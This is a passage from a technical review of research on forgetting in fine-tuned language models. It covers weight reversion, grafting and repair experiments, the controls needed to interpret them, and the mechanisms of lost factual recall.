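Restoring the chosen block more than doubled Llama's coverage and more than tripled Gemma's, while lowering precision by less than two points. Restoring the first layers did not improve coverage, so the gain depends on which layers are restored. Restoring the last layers improved coverage but lowered precision more than restoring the chosen block did. Restoring the block also gave higher coverage than averaging the two complete checkpoints, with the mixing ratio chosen on the same random-number task.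 Averaging had slightly higher precision, so the comparison is not at exactly equal quality, but the difference in coverage is large.

The published figures for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, don't support the same comparison. Its chosen block, layers 12 to 27, is the last 16 of its 28 layers, so the control at the end of the network should be the same model. But the two have precisions of 98% and 70%, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

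The repair carried over to longer texts. Llama's poems became more varied, with the diversity score rising from 0.144 to 0.240, but the quality score that another model gave them fell from 79.0 to 75.4. On maths problems that the tuned Gemma had failed, the repaired version succeeded on the first sampled attempt 21% of the time, compared with 1% before. This gain somewhat overstates the repair's benefit, because on problems the tuned model already gets wrong, almost any change to the model had more room to help than to hurt.

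Restoring more layers from the same starting point steadily raised diversity and gradually lowered quality. Diversity didn't return at any single layer, so the damage is probably spread over the middle of the network. The tests of questions, writing and maths didn't include the pre-trained models, so we can't calculate what fraction of the lost diversity the repair recovered. Zhang and colleagues also ran only the reversions, and didn't graft the middle layers' changes into the pre-trained Llama. Doing so would test whether those changes are enough to make it repetitive, or whether they do so only together with changes elsewhere.

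## What recovery shows, and what failure to recover shows

Suppose an experimenter resets a group of weights P to its base values and the lost capability returns. It is tempting to conclude that the trade-off between the old ability and the new one lives in P. That conclusion bundles together several claims, and each has its own way of failing:

1. The change in P caused the loss. But perhaps almost any edit of that kind would have raised the score.
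2. The tuned model still had the ability, and the change in P only hid it. But perhaps training erased the ability and the base weights brought it back.
3. The loss comes from P and nowhere else. But reverting some other part might restore the ability just as well.
4. The same change in P produced the target gain. But the gain may come from elsewhere, or from other weights within P.
5. P is the right place to repair the model or to restrict the next training run. But the place where a loss arose may be a poor place to fix it.

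There is a trade-off in P only if the target score falls when reverting P restores recall. If recall returns and the target score stays the same, P was the site of the loss, but there was no trade-off there. Even if the target score does fall, separate weights within P may produce the two effects, as in the two-weight model used earlier for interpolation. One can test this by dividing P into smaller parts and reverting each of them. If reverting one part restores recall without lowering the target score, the effects are separable. If no part does this, that is some evidence that the effects share weights, but only for the divisions tried.

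### Base weights can bring the ability back with them

The base checkpoint has the old ability by definition, so restoring its weights may import the ability again. Imagine a layer that holds a table of 1,000 facts, plus one weight that acts as a switch and lets the table reach the output. Fine-tuning could turn the switch off, which hides the facts, or overwrite the table, which erases them. Recall falls to zero either way, but different tests give different results:

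| Test | Switch turned off | Table overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole layer | All facts return | All facts return |
| Turn the switch back on | All facts return | Nothing returns |
| Retrain on half of the facts | The other half returns too | The other half stays lost |

Resetting the layer gives 100% recovery in both cases, and in both cases the change in this layer caused the loss. But the reset is no evidence that the tuned model still held the facts. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) showed the same problem with activations, where answers that seem to return in the edited model can come from the donor model.

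Three kinds of test avoid the problem because they add nothing from the base checkpoint. The easiest is to change the prompt. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prompt alone restored lost capabilities. If rewording a question brings back the right answer, and the new wording doesn't give the answer away, the tuned weights must have held it. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the capability is gone, since another prompt might have worked.

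A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Probes can find knowledge that never reaches the output. However, a probe trained on labelled examples may learn the task itself, so experimenters should score it on new questions and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels. The model also may not use the information that a probe can read.

Showing that the model still uses the old knowledge is therefore more convincing. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions (three out of six in one setting). The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But when an omitted expansion appeared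 earlier in a sequence, the models still treated it as interchangeable with the others and predicted the next token almost as well as possible.

This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps, then declined too as the internal representations drifted. The number of steps until the models stopped producing the deleted expansions scaled inversely with the learning rate, and the number until the later decline scaled with its inverse square. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. Whether a capability is hidden or gone can depend on how long fine-tuning has lasted, so evidence from an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

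Brief retraining on some of the old material can reveal whether the rest is still there, as in the test for spurious forgetting. But the retraining might teach the ability afresh, so the experiment needs a comparison model that never had it. Retraining on unrelated data largely avoids this problem. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that an erased concept can return even when the later training examples are unrelated to it. During that training, the weights kept moving along the line of the original erasure, so random drift alone does not explain the recovery well.

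### How much an edit could import

Edits to the weights differ greatly in how much information they could bring in from the base checkpoint. One measure is how many numbers someone with only the tuned model would need to be sent to make the edit. Restoring a layer of 200 million weights would take 200 million numbers, enough to hold a great many facts. Deleting one direction from the update of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix would take two vectors of 2,048 numbers each, about 0.1% as many numbers as the matrix contains.

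The form of the edit limits it further. The deleted part of the update can be written as s·uvᵀ, where s is its size and u and v are vectors of length 1. For an input x, removing it changes the matrix's output by

−s (v · x) u

The edit adds the same vector u for every question, and only the amount varies. It can turn a suppressed ability back on, but it cannot supply a thousand different answers. Palit and colleagues deleted one direction from each weight update in OLMo 2, and old facts returned. This is therefore better evidence that the tuned model still held those facts than recovery after restoring a layer would be. Editing every matrix allows more freedom than editing one, but the edits still contain far fewer numbers than a single restored layer.

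### A repair from a separately trained network

Recovery doesn't require any base weights. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 specialised datasets, then repaired the resulting models without changing the tuned weights. They attached a small side network of about 10 million weights, which reads the tuned model's internal states and adds a correction just before the output. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the specialised domain. They trained side networks for nine of the models on labelled general questions. They then trained another network to generate side networks for new models, based on how each model's activations differed from the base model's on 150 general prompts.

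For the three domains held out in their main comparison, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned score in their own domains. The first figure flatters the repair, because the tuned models had not lost everything. Averaging the published benchmark scores for Qwen gives:

| Qwen model tuned on | Base | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
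|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 63.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Voice commands | 63.3 | 46.2 | 55.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.3 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

Across the three models, the repair recovered about 77% of the loss. But the model tuned on reading comprehension had lost almost nothing, and the repair still raised its score by 3.6 points, to well above the base model's. On one benchmark, the base model scored 51.4, the tuned model 59.9 and the repaired model 70.4. The side network had evidently learned to answer such questions better from its labelled examples, so part of the recovery in the other two models is probably new learning too.

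Tang and colleagues also tried a single repair shared by all the models. It scored 2.24 points lower on average than the tailored repairs, so it kept about two thirds of the improvement. Because the shared repair is identical for every model, it could be undoing damage they all have in common, but not damage specific to each one.

We can infer little from the high domain scores about whether gain and loss were separable in the delta, because the gate switches the correction off for domain prompts and leaves the fine-tuned model to answer them. When Tang and colleagues kept the correction on for every prompt, the domain scores fell. HyperRepair may be useful for repairing a model, but its success is not evidence about where fine-tuning damaged the model or what survived.

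### When restoring P changes nothing

Reverting P may bring nothing back even if the loss lies in P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives several reasons why copying an activation can fail to restore a behaviour that depends on it: the copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on directions spread over many components. All of these can also happen when reverting weights.

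Restoring part of a model can do more harm than good if that part doesn't match the rest. Asiaee copied activations from a Pythia model tuned on maths word problems into its base model and measured how much of the gain in answer likelihood this recovered. Copying all the attention heads recovered 74% of the gain, while copying all 24 feed-forward blocks gave −161%, far worse than the base model. Copying both recovered 100%, so the feed-forward blocks did contribute, but only alongside attention heads that matched them. When components were tested one at a time, feed-forward blocks took nearly all of the top five places. The −161% result alone would therefore have misled an experimenter about whether the feed-forward blocks contributed.

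The same can happen when someone puts base layers into a tuned model. As with interpolation, a rise in perplexity on ordinary text is a warning sign. Reverting P only halfway, or together with neighbouring layers, may then show an effect that the full swap hid.

Redundancy, as in the earlier two-layer example and the CLIP experiments, is harder to notice because the edited model works normally. Grafting the change in P into the base model can expose it.

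Later layers can also cancel a repair. Suppose fine-tuning weakened a fact's signal in layer 5 and also made layer 20 suppress it. Restoring layer 5 brings the signal back, but layer 20 still suppresses it. Liao and colleagues point out that the later layers keep running after a weight edit and can compensate for it. Measuring the signal just after P as well as at the output can show whether this happened. Later layers also complicate successes. As Sharma and Trivedi note, a reversal may only mean that the later layers cannot overcome the base model's signal, so showing where the change lies also requires the opposite swap.

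Finally, the score may be too coarse. Asiaee's tuned models were near chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For 29% to 46% of the components, patching left accuracy exactly unchanged, and the ranking of components by accuracy was unrelated to their ranking by answer likelihood. Sampling noise can also make a modest but real effect look like zero, since a score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

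To argue that P is not involved, one therefore needs an edited model that otherwise works, a sensitive score that doesn't change, and a graft that does no harm. It also helps to show that the method can locate a loss when there is one. One can cause a loss by training only one layer and check that the same sweep picks out that layer, as Dankers and Titov did for memorised labels.

### A cause, a place to edit and a place to train

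Knowing where a loss arose doesn't necessarily tell us the best place to fix it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a related assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a sentence and measures which restored activations bring back the right answer. They then used the editing method ROME to overwrite the fact with a false one at various layers.

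Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Also accounting for where tracing had located the fact raised this to 94.8%. At every tested layer except the last, edits achieved on average over 96% of the maximum possible change in probability. In other variants, including erasing and strengthening existing facts, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others.

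This result undermines the inference from "this edit works" to "this is where the knowledge is", because edits at many other layers may work equally well. It does not directly contradict a finding from weight reversion, since tracing locates activations, whereas in weight reversion the experimenter has already made an edit and seen it work.

Asiaee's experiments add training to the comparison. Besides the maths and MMLU versions of Pythia-410M, a small open model, they include one tuned on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Copying the activations of five of its components into the base model recovered 103% of the gain in answer likelihood. Copying five components also recovered over 90% of the gain on MMLU.

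The high figures come from a score that covered both the reference answer and an end-of-text marker. Learning to stop after the answer accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA. On the answer itself, the tuned models did no better than a constant guess based on answer frequencies in the test set, and the PubMedQA model answered yes to 99.7% of the questions. The five components therefore mostly carried changes in format and preferred answer rather than biomedical knowledge.

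Asiaee also derived a condition under which a successful patch leads to successful training in the same place:

loss of the local update ≤ loss of the tuned model + L × (patching gap + fitting gap)

The patching gap is the average distance between the patched model's outputs and the tuned model's. The fitting gap is the distance between the patched model's outputs and those of a model updated only near the chosen components. L is the limit on how quickly the loss can change with the outputs. Finding the right components can make the patching gap small, but it doesn't guarantee a small fitting gap, because a local update has to produce from the base model's signals what a patch copies from the whole tuned network.

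To see whether localisation helped in practice, Asiaee trained LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to frozen weights, on different choices of layers. The number of trainable weights was exactly the same for every choice. The table gives the average loss on test questions over nine adapter sizes and three seeds, where lower is better:

| Where the adapter went | Maths | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
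| Layers chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Layers that moved most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All layers, with thinner adapters | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On maths, the layers chosen by patching did worst of these four. On the other two tasks, they beat random layers by less than the variation between seeds. Asiaee thought the choice might matter more for very small adapters and tried one to three layers on MMLU and PubMedQA, but again found no reliable advantage. A ranking that included the feed-forward blocks might do better, but this experiment doesn't support using a patching map to choose which layers to train.

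The same caution applies to preventing a loss. Even if reverting layer 12 restores recall, freezing layer 12 in the next training run may not preserve it, because the training objective would be the same and could cause the same damage through changes to other layers. Only a new run with layer 12 frozen can show whether freezing it prevents the loss.

### Repairs that work on any damage

A repair can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the cause of the loss. The fixed correction that Yang used to improve web-text prediction is an example. If z_v(x) is the score that a model gives to token v after the text x, the corrected probability is

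p(v | x) ∝ exp( z_v(x)/T + b_v )

A temperature T above 1 makes all predictions less confident, and b_v is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. Neither depends on the text. If further training had mainly given a model a general preference for certain tokens, b_v should remove much of the loss.

A correction fitted to web text can improve any model on web text, including the base. Yang therefore fitted one to each model and counted only the extra benefit to the further-trained one:

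recovered share = 1 − (corrected tuned loss − corrected base loss) / (tuned loss − base loss)

Subtracting the undamaged model's improvement can change the result a lot. In one simulation, the damaged model's improvement was 47% of the loss before the subtraction and 30% after.

With token bonuses alone, the correction recovered less than 10% of the loss in every further-trained model. Adding a temperature gave the best result, 36%, in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, where the fitted temperature was 1.28. The base models had temperatures very close to 1. This looks like evidence that instruction tuning had made the model overconfident and that overconfidence explained a third of its loss.

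But the correction recovered 29% in the randomly damaged model, which had only noise in its output weights and no built-in change in temperature or token preferences. The correction probably helped because noise makes some predictions more extreme without making them more accurate, and a higher temperature softens them. If so, many kinds of damage would cause overconfidence, and reducing it would help whatever the cause.

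The simulation's 29% can't serve as a threshold for real models, because the simulation used a vocabulary of 400 tokens and one level of damage, and it fitted a bonus for every token. The fits for real models adjusted only the 4,096 most common tokens.

The failures in Yang's experiment are in some ways more informative. The two Qwen models with further training on maths had the largest losses, and the correction recovered about 1% in each. A general change in confidence or token preferences can therefore explain very little of their losses, at least as far as Yang's method of fitting the correction can show.

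For weight edits, the corresponding control is to apply the same repair to models damaged in other ways. If averaging a layer with its base version restores recall equally well after random noise has caused a similar loss, the repair's success is not evidence about what fine-tuning did.

### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| Reverting P restores the ability, and equal-size random edits do not | The change in P contributes to the loss in this tuned model, though the base weights may have supplied the ability |
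| Grafting the change in P into the base model also breaks the ability | The change in P is enough to cause loss on its own |
| A new prompt, retraining on unrelated data or deleting one direction restores the ability | The tuned model probably still held it |
| Reverting P restores the ability, but none of those tests does | Training may have erased the ability, or the tests may have missed it |
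| The ability returns and the target gain stays | The loss is separable from the gain in this delta |
| The target gain falls as the ability returns | P contributes to both, perhaps through different weights |
| Reverting P does nothing, and predictions on ordinary text get worse | Nothing about P, because the mixed model is damaged |
| Reverting and grafting P both do nothing, and the model otherwise works | P has no detectable effect alone, but may matter as part of a larger group |
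| Random edits or a generic correction recover as much | The recovery does not support any particular cause |
| Training in P works no better than training elsewhere | P is not a special place to train, though its change may still have caused the loss |

No single edit can establish all of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about circuits: strong evidence combines restoring a behaviour, destroying it, preserving it with a simpler replacement and repeating the effect on new examples. For a lost capability, five controls cover most of the objections:

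- **Equal-size random edits.** These should match the real edit in the number of weights per layer and in the distance they move, and there should be several of them.
- **The target gain.** Every edited model needs a score on the target task as well as on the lost capability.
- **Both directions of the swap.** Reverting P and grafting its change into the base model can give different answers, so a claim about P needs both.
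- **Several strengths.** Moving P a quarter, half and all of the way back can reveal an effect that a full swap hides by damaging the model.
- **Several seeds.** Asiaee's rankings of components had an average correlation of 0.96 between training seeds on maths but only 0.44 on MMLU, so a map from one run may describe little more than that run.

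## Factual recall

Training a language model on questions and answers can lower its accuracy on facts it could already recall. Ye and colleagues measured this drop in five Llama models and then tried to reverse it in Llama-3-8B by restoring weights to their values from before the training.

They first sorted facts by how well the pre-trained model knew them. For each fact, they took 21 unfinished sentences, such as "Painblanc is located in", and sampled ten completions of each. They then divided the facts into five groups by how often the model completed them correctly: never, up to 25% of the time, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on questions about places from a single group, with one pass through the data. The score is the average accuracy over five test groups sorted in the same way, so obscure facts count as much as well-known ones.

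Accuracy peaked at 240 training questions. With 1,920 never-known facts, it was about 9 points lower than with 240, averaged over repeated runs. Part of this loss was on facts the model had known very well. On test facts from the top group, the model tuned on 1,920 never-known facts scored 83%, while a model tuned on 1,920 facts from the top group scored 93%.

### Restoring the most-changed weights

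To repair the models, Ye and colleagues ranked every weight by its relative change, |after − before| / |before|, and reset the top 1%, 3%, 5% and so on to their pre-trained values. The table gives accuracy for the models tuned on 1,920 questions. Each of the last five columns shows a model tuned on one group. The second column gives the restored weights' share of the total relative change, measured in the first of these models.

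| Weights restored | Relative change undone | Never known | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 44.96 | 52.43 | 58.80 | 57.70 | 55.22 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.73 | 53.72 | 59.85 | 58.68 | 55.88 |
| 10% | 87% | 52.10 | 57.14 | 61.67 | 60.02 | 58.24 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.81 | 58.33 | 62.21 | 58.93 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 96% | 55.44 | 22.06 | 59.97 | 6.92 | 56.50 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

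Restoring 20% of the weights improved all five models. The model tuned on never-known facts gained the most and was still improving at 40%, with a gain of 10.48 points. At 40%, the model tuned on barely known facts had fallen from 52.43 to 22.06, and at 60% every model scored close to zero.

The claim that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary comes from the second column. The 90% is a share of the total relative change, and about a fifth of the weights account for it. Relative change is an odd measure of how much training did. A weight that went from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has a relative change of 1, and one that went from 0.1 to 0.1001 has a relative change of 0.001, although both moved by 0.0001.

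AdamW, the optimiser used here, tends to move weights by similar distances because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If all weights moved equally far, ranking them by relative change would rank them by how close to zero they started. The total would then grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights included, so each doubling would add about the same amount. The published shares roughly follow this pattern, with 82% for the top 5% of weights and 87%, 92% and 96% for the top 10%, 20% and 40%. They are also almost identical in all ten tuned models, whichever group of facts and however many questions each model saw. So the concentration is probably a property of the pre-trained weights and the formula, and has little to do with what the model learned.

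On that reading, restoring the top 20% undoes about a fifth of the squared length of the delta, not nine tenths. The collapse between 40% and 60% is also less mysterious, because that step reset another fifth of all the model's weights, even though it seems to undo only the last 2 or 3% of the change.

Resetting a fifth of the weights might have much the same effect as interpolating the whole model to α = 0.8, or resetting a random fifth, but Ye and colleagues tried neither control. They report that about 81% of the restored weights are in the feed-forward blocks, which matches those blocks' share of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers. The restored weights are also spread nearly evenly over the layers, from 3.8% in the first to 2.8% in the last, where an equal split would put 3.1% in each. So there is little sign that the ranking picks out a particular part of the network.

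### What the gain and the collapse show

Restoring 20% of the weights raised test accuracy by 9.85 points in the model tuned on never-known facts, and lowered its accuracy on its own training questions only from 16.6% to 15.2%. In the model tuned on the 25–50% group, accuracy on the training questions rose from 83.4% to 89.1%. Part of the loss could therefore be reversed without giving up much of the gain on the training questions, although the first model had gained little there.

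We can't compute how much of the lost recall came back, because Ye and colleagues give no score for the pre-trained model on the same question prompts. Restoring the weights could also have brought facts back from the base checkpoint, as any reversion can.

The collapse is weak evidence about facts because it isn't specific to them. Under the same procedure, summarisation and grade-school maths scores held steady with up to 20% of the weights restored, but the maths score was zero at 40%. More importantly, restoring 100% of the weights gives the pre-trained model, which can complete many of these facts when given an unfinished sentence. It may simply be unable to answer in the test's format, which wraps each question in markers introduced by fine-tuning. A mixed model could also fail because its parts no longer work together. Scoring the collapsed models on the original unfinished sentences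 would help distinguish these explanations.

Restoring whole blocks of layers supports the same conclusion, since no single block stands out as the source of the loss. Judging by the scores, this test used the models tuned on 240 questions. Restoring the first four layers cut accuracy to between 3% and 22% in four of the five models, so the rest of the tuned model evidently depends on changes in those layers. Restoring any block of four between the ninth layer and the twenty-eighth changed accuracy by less than a point. In the model tuned on never-known facts, the best single block recovered 2.3 points, about half the gain from scattered restoration.

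### Forgetting that reverses itself

The original evidence that a fall in recall can be spurious came from the test described at the start, in which the model is trained briefly on half of the old facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* attributes the fall to new training undoing the old task's alignment, which is roughly the learned way of turning stored knowledge into answers. It finds that the bottom layers play a large part in this, and its remedy is to freeze those layers and the input embeddings.

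Palit and colleagues found a case where old facts come back without any retraining, so the model can't have relearned them. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of 4,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, giving people in set A answers from one half and people in set B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

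When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they came only from B's half, recall of B held up fairly well, but recall of A went through three phases:

1. It collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
2. It partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although no fact from A ever reappeared in training.
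3. It then eroded slowly and did not return.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers of A's half for 86% of the facts in A. The model had become biased towards the other half's answers, but could still distinguish between A's answers.

### A small model of the collapse

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a network that maps a key (the question) to a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

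k_i = √ρ · μ + √(1 − ρ) · e_i

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, e_i is a random direction belonging to fact i alone, both have length 1, and ρ sets how much the keys have in common. (They write α for ρ.) In biographies, the shared part would correspond to the wording that all questions about birthplaces have in common. The network's predicted probabilities are

p_i = softmax( W_2 · RMS(W_1 k_i) )

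The matrix W_1 turns the key into an internal state h_i, and RMS rescales that state to a fixed length. W_2 then turns the rescaled state into a score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A training step on a new fact moves the state of an old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to ρ for every pair. The state h_a of any old fact a therefore moves at the rate

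dh_a/dt ≈ −ρ · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a. All the old facts move together, and in the direction that favours whatever the new answers have in common. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes towards one half or the other largely cancel, and there is no collapse.

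The recovery comes from the rescaling. Let s be the size of the shared shift and σ the length of the part of each state that is specific to its fact. Then approximately

ds/dt = ρ√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the right new answers over the model's current guesses, and γ_own measures the same for the fact-specific part. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new facts, so γ_own is negative and the shift grows. Because the state has a fixed length after rescaling, a bigger shift leaves less room for the fact-specific part, which at this stage is a help, since that part points to wrong answers.

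Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_own becomes positive. By then γ_shared is close to zero, because the shared direction can select the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it. The shift interferes with the new facts, so training shrinks it, and the old facts reappear as a side effect. Without the rescaling, the equation reduces to ds/dt = ργ_shared, which has no term that shrinks the shift, and the collapse was permanent in simulations.

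Erosion instead comes from small pushes that each old fact receives from new facts with similar keys. These pushes accumulate, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the memory returned a wrong answer for an old fact, that answer belonged to the most similar new fact twice as often as to a random new fact.

Interventions on the update to W_1 separate the collapse from the erosion. At the lowest point of the collapse, removing the part of the update that acts on μ raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, when erosion had set in, the same edit raised it from 55% to 91%. Blocking that part throughout training prevented the collapse but did not reduce the lasting loss. After 5,000 steps, the memory recalled 45% of the old facts with the block and 51% without it.

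Replay gives a similar result. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into every training batch, the lowest recall of the other old facts rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. Practice on some old facts mostly repairs what all of them share, so the retraining test detects hidden facts well but can't repair individual facts that have eroded.

### Which weights carry the shift

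The small transformer behaved like the associative memory. Subtracting the average change in the answer scores of the old facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then took the model near the bottom of its collapse, restored one group of weights at a time, and measured how much of the shared shift disappeared:

| Weights restored | Attention only | With feed-forward blocks |
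|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output | 84% | 47% |
| Attention query and key | 11% | 3% |
| Feed-forward blocks | none in the model | 46% |

The 84% comes from the first transformer, which had no feed-forward blocks, so the value and output weights were almost the only place where it could write content into its internal states. In the model with feed-forward blocks, the feed-forward weights and the value and output weights contributed about equally to the shift. In both models, the query and key weights, which determine where attention reads from, contributed little at this point. These percentages measure the shift, and restoring 84% of the shift need not restore 84% of recall.

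### Deleting one direction in OLMo 2

A pre-trained language model isn't designed to meet the toy model's conditions, so Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts that it could recall before fine-tuning. In one run, they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In the other, they used real products whose manufacturers it could not recall. In both runs, no new answer began with the same token as an old one.

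Each weight update is a sum of pieces s·uvᵀ, and the edit deletes the largest one, the top singular direction. It does this for all 112 attention and feed-forward matrices and leaves the input and output embeddings as tuned. The control deletes a random piece of the same size instead. Before tuning, recall of the old facts was 87%.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, tuned | Top direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts, tuned | New facts, top direction removed |
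|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

At step 400 the edit recovered about 65% of the loss in the first run and 75% in the second, although the pieces it deleted held only about 15% of the squared length of a typical update. The edit also brought the loss on ordinary text back close to its original level, so the recovery didn't come from damaging something else.

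However, the edited models also lost some of the new facts. Assuming the base model knew none of them, the edited models kept 44% and 66% of the target gain. Adding the recovery percentages gives totals of 109% and 141%, while choosing at random between the two checkpoints would give 100%. For invented people, the trade is only slightly better than that baseline. Palit and colleagues also compared the edited model with earlier checkpoints from the same training run at equal accuracy on the new facts. In the run on real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 73%. The edit therefore isn't equivalent to stopping training sooner. They didn't compare it with scaling down the whole delta.

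The random control is also fairly weak. A random piece s·uvᵀ acts only on the part of the input along v, and in a space of about 2,000 dimensions that part is tiny for nearly every input, so it is not surprising that removing the piece changed nothing. Removing the second or third largest direction would be a harder test of whether the top one is special.

### Arbitrary facts and real facts

With invented people, recall of the old facts dropped sharply, partly recovered and then gradually declined, as in the small models. Recall never recovered with real products, and it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

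Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to what can be inferred from a name. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared direction soon stops being useful and training removes it. The kind of product does give a clue to the kind of manufacturer, as a car was probably made by a carmaker. The shared direction keeps helping with such guesses, so training preserves it and the old facts stay hidden. If this is right, the regularities that help a model generalise to new facts also keep it from recalling old ones. The edit restored most of the old facts that further training never brought back, which supports part of this account.

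The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. One run used facts about people and the other used facts about products, and the runs also differed in the numbers of facts and possible answers. OLMo 2 1B was the only pre-trained model tested. Palit and colleagues expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data because their memory model is deliberately extreme. The recall scores also count only the first token of each answer.

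In these runs, OLMo 2's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% during the first 25 to 30 steps. For every fact gained, the right answer had already ranked first among the possible answers, but a continuation that wasn't an answer had ranked higher. The model first learned to give an answer, and the damage came afterwards. Llama could well have gone through the same two stages, which may help to explain its peak at 240 questions.

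### Weakening instruction tuning

An older result concerns ordinary instruction tuning rather than training on facts. In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) subtracted the weights of pre-trained models from those of their instruction-tuned versions and added the difference back at reduced strength, which is equivalent to interpolating between the two. Reducing this difference in Llama-3, with no further training, improved its answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, when it had no documents to consult.

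They concluded that instruction tuning had probably degraded knowledge from pre-training, though comparing the endpoints alone would not suggest this. The pre-trained Llama-3 gave the exact reference answer to 3% of the questions and the instruction-tuned one to 34%, so by the definition used here there was no lost capability to recover. The best result came from interpolating between the two models, as with some of the image models.

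Such a peak has at least two possible explanations. Instruction tuning may teach a model to answer questions but also hide some facts, so that adding only part of the instruction delta gives the best balance. Or the intermediate model may benefit from combining two sets of predictions, with no facts hidden. The result also depends on the scoring measure. One measure gives partial credit for the share of the reference answer that appears anywhere in the response, and the other requires the whole answer to appear. Fleshman and Van Durme also combined half of the instruction delta with half of an update trained on unrelated documents. For Llama-3, the partial-credit score rose from 46 to between 52 and 54, but the share of responses containing the whole answer rose only from 34% to between 34% and 36%. For Mistral-7B, that share rose from 22% to 23% with one set of documents and to 27% with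 the other. Fleshman and Van Durme note that different prompts could change the results.

### Output embeddings of tokens that never appear

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) locate forgetting in a rather different place. They trained models further on new text, mainly Korean, and measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on English and code, which is a broader measure than recall of particular facts.

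They also froze one group of weights throughout training, instead of restoring weights afterwards, and measured how much less the model forgot. In five of six models, freezing the least active part of the output embeddings prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the model learned Korean just as well. Freezing equally inactive weights in the input embeddings or the layers prevented almost none of it.

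An output embedding is a vector w_t for each token t in the vocabulary, and its product with the model's final internal state h is the score of that token. For one training position the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

where p_t is the predicted probability of t, y is the correct token, and the bracket is 1 if t is correct and 0 otherwise. If t never occurs in the new text, the bracket is always 0. Every step then pushes w_t away from h, making the token slightly less likely, and nothing ever pushes it back.

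These gradients are tiny, but Adam makes them count. Its step is approximately

η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is normally 10⁻⁸. For a gradient that always points the same way, m and √v are about equal in size. The step is then close to η, however small the gradient. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which slows exactly these weights. In seven stable set-ups, with models of up to 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting.

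The title overstates the results. Freezing the more active weights in the layers also removed much of the forgetting, up to 57% in one model. This usually removed much of the new learning too, but in OLMo 2, freezing the most active of these groups removed 25% of the forgetting and 1% of the learning. The results suggest that forgetting can be prevented in the output embeddings with little loss of new learning, not that all of it happens there.

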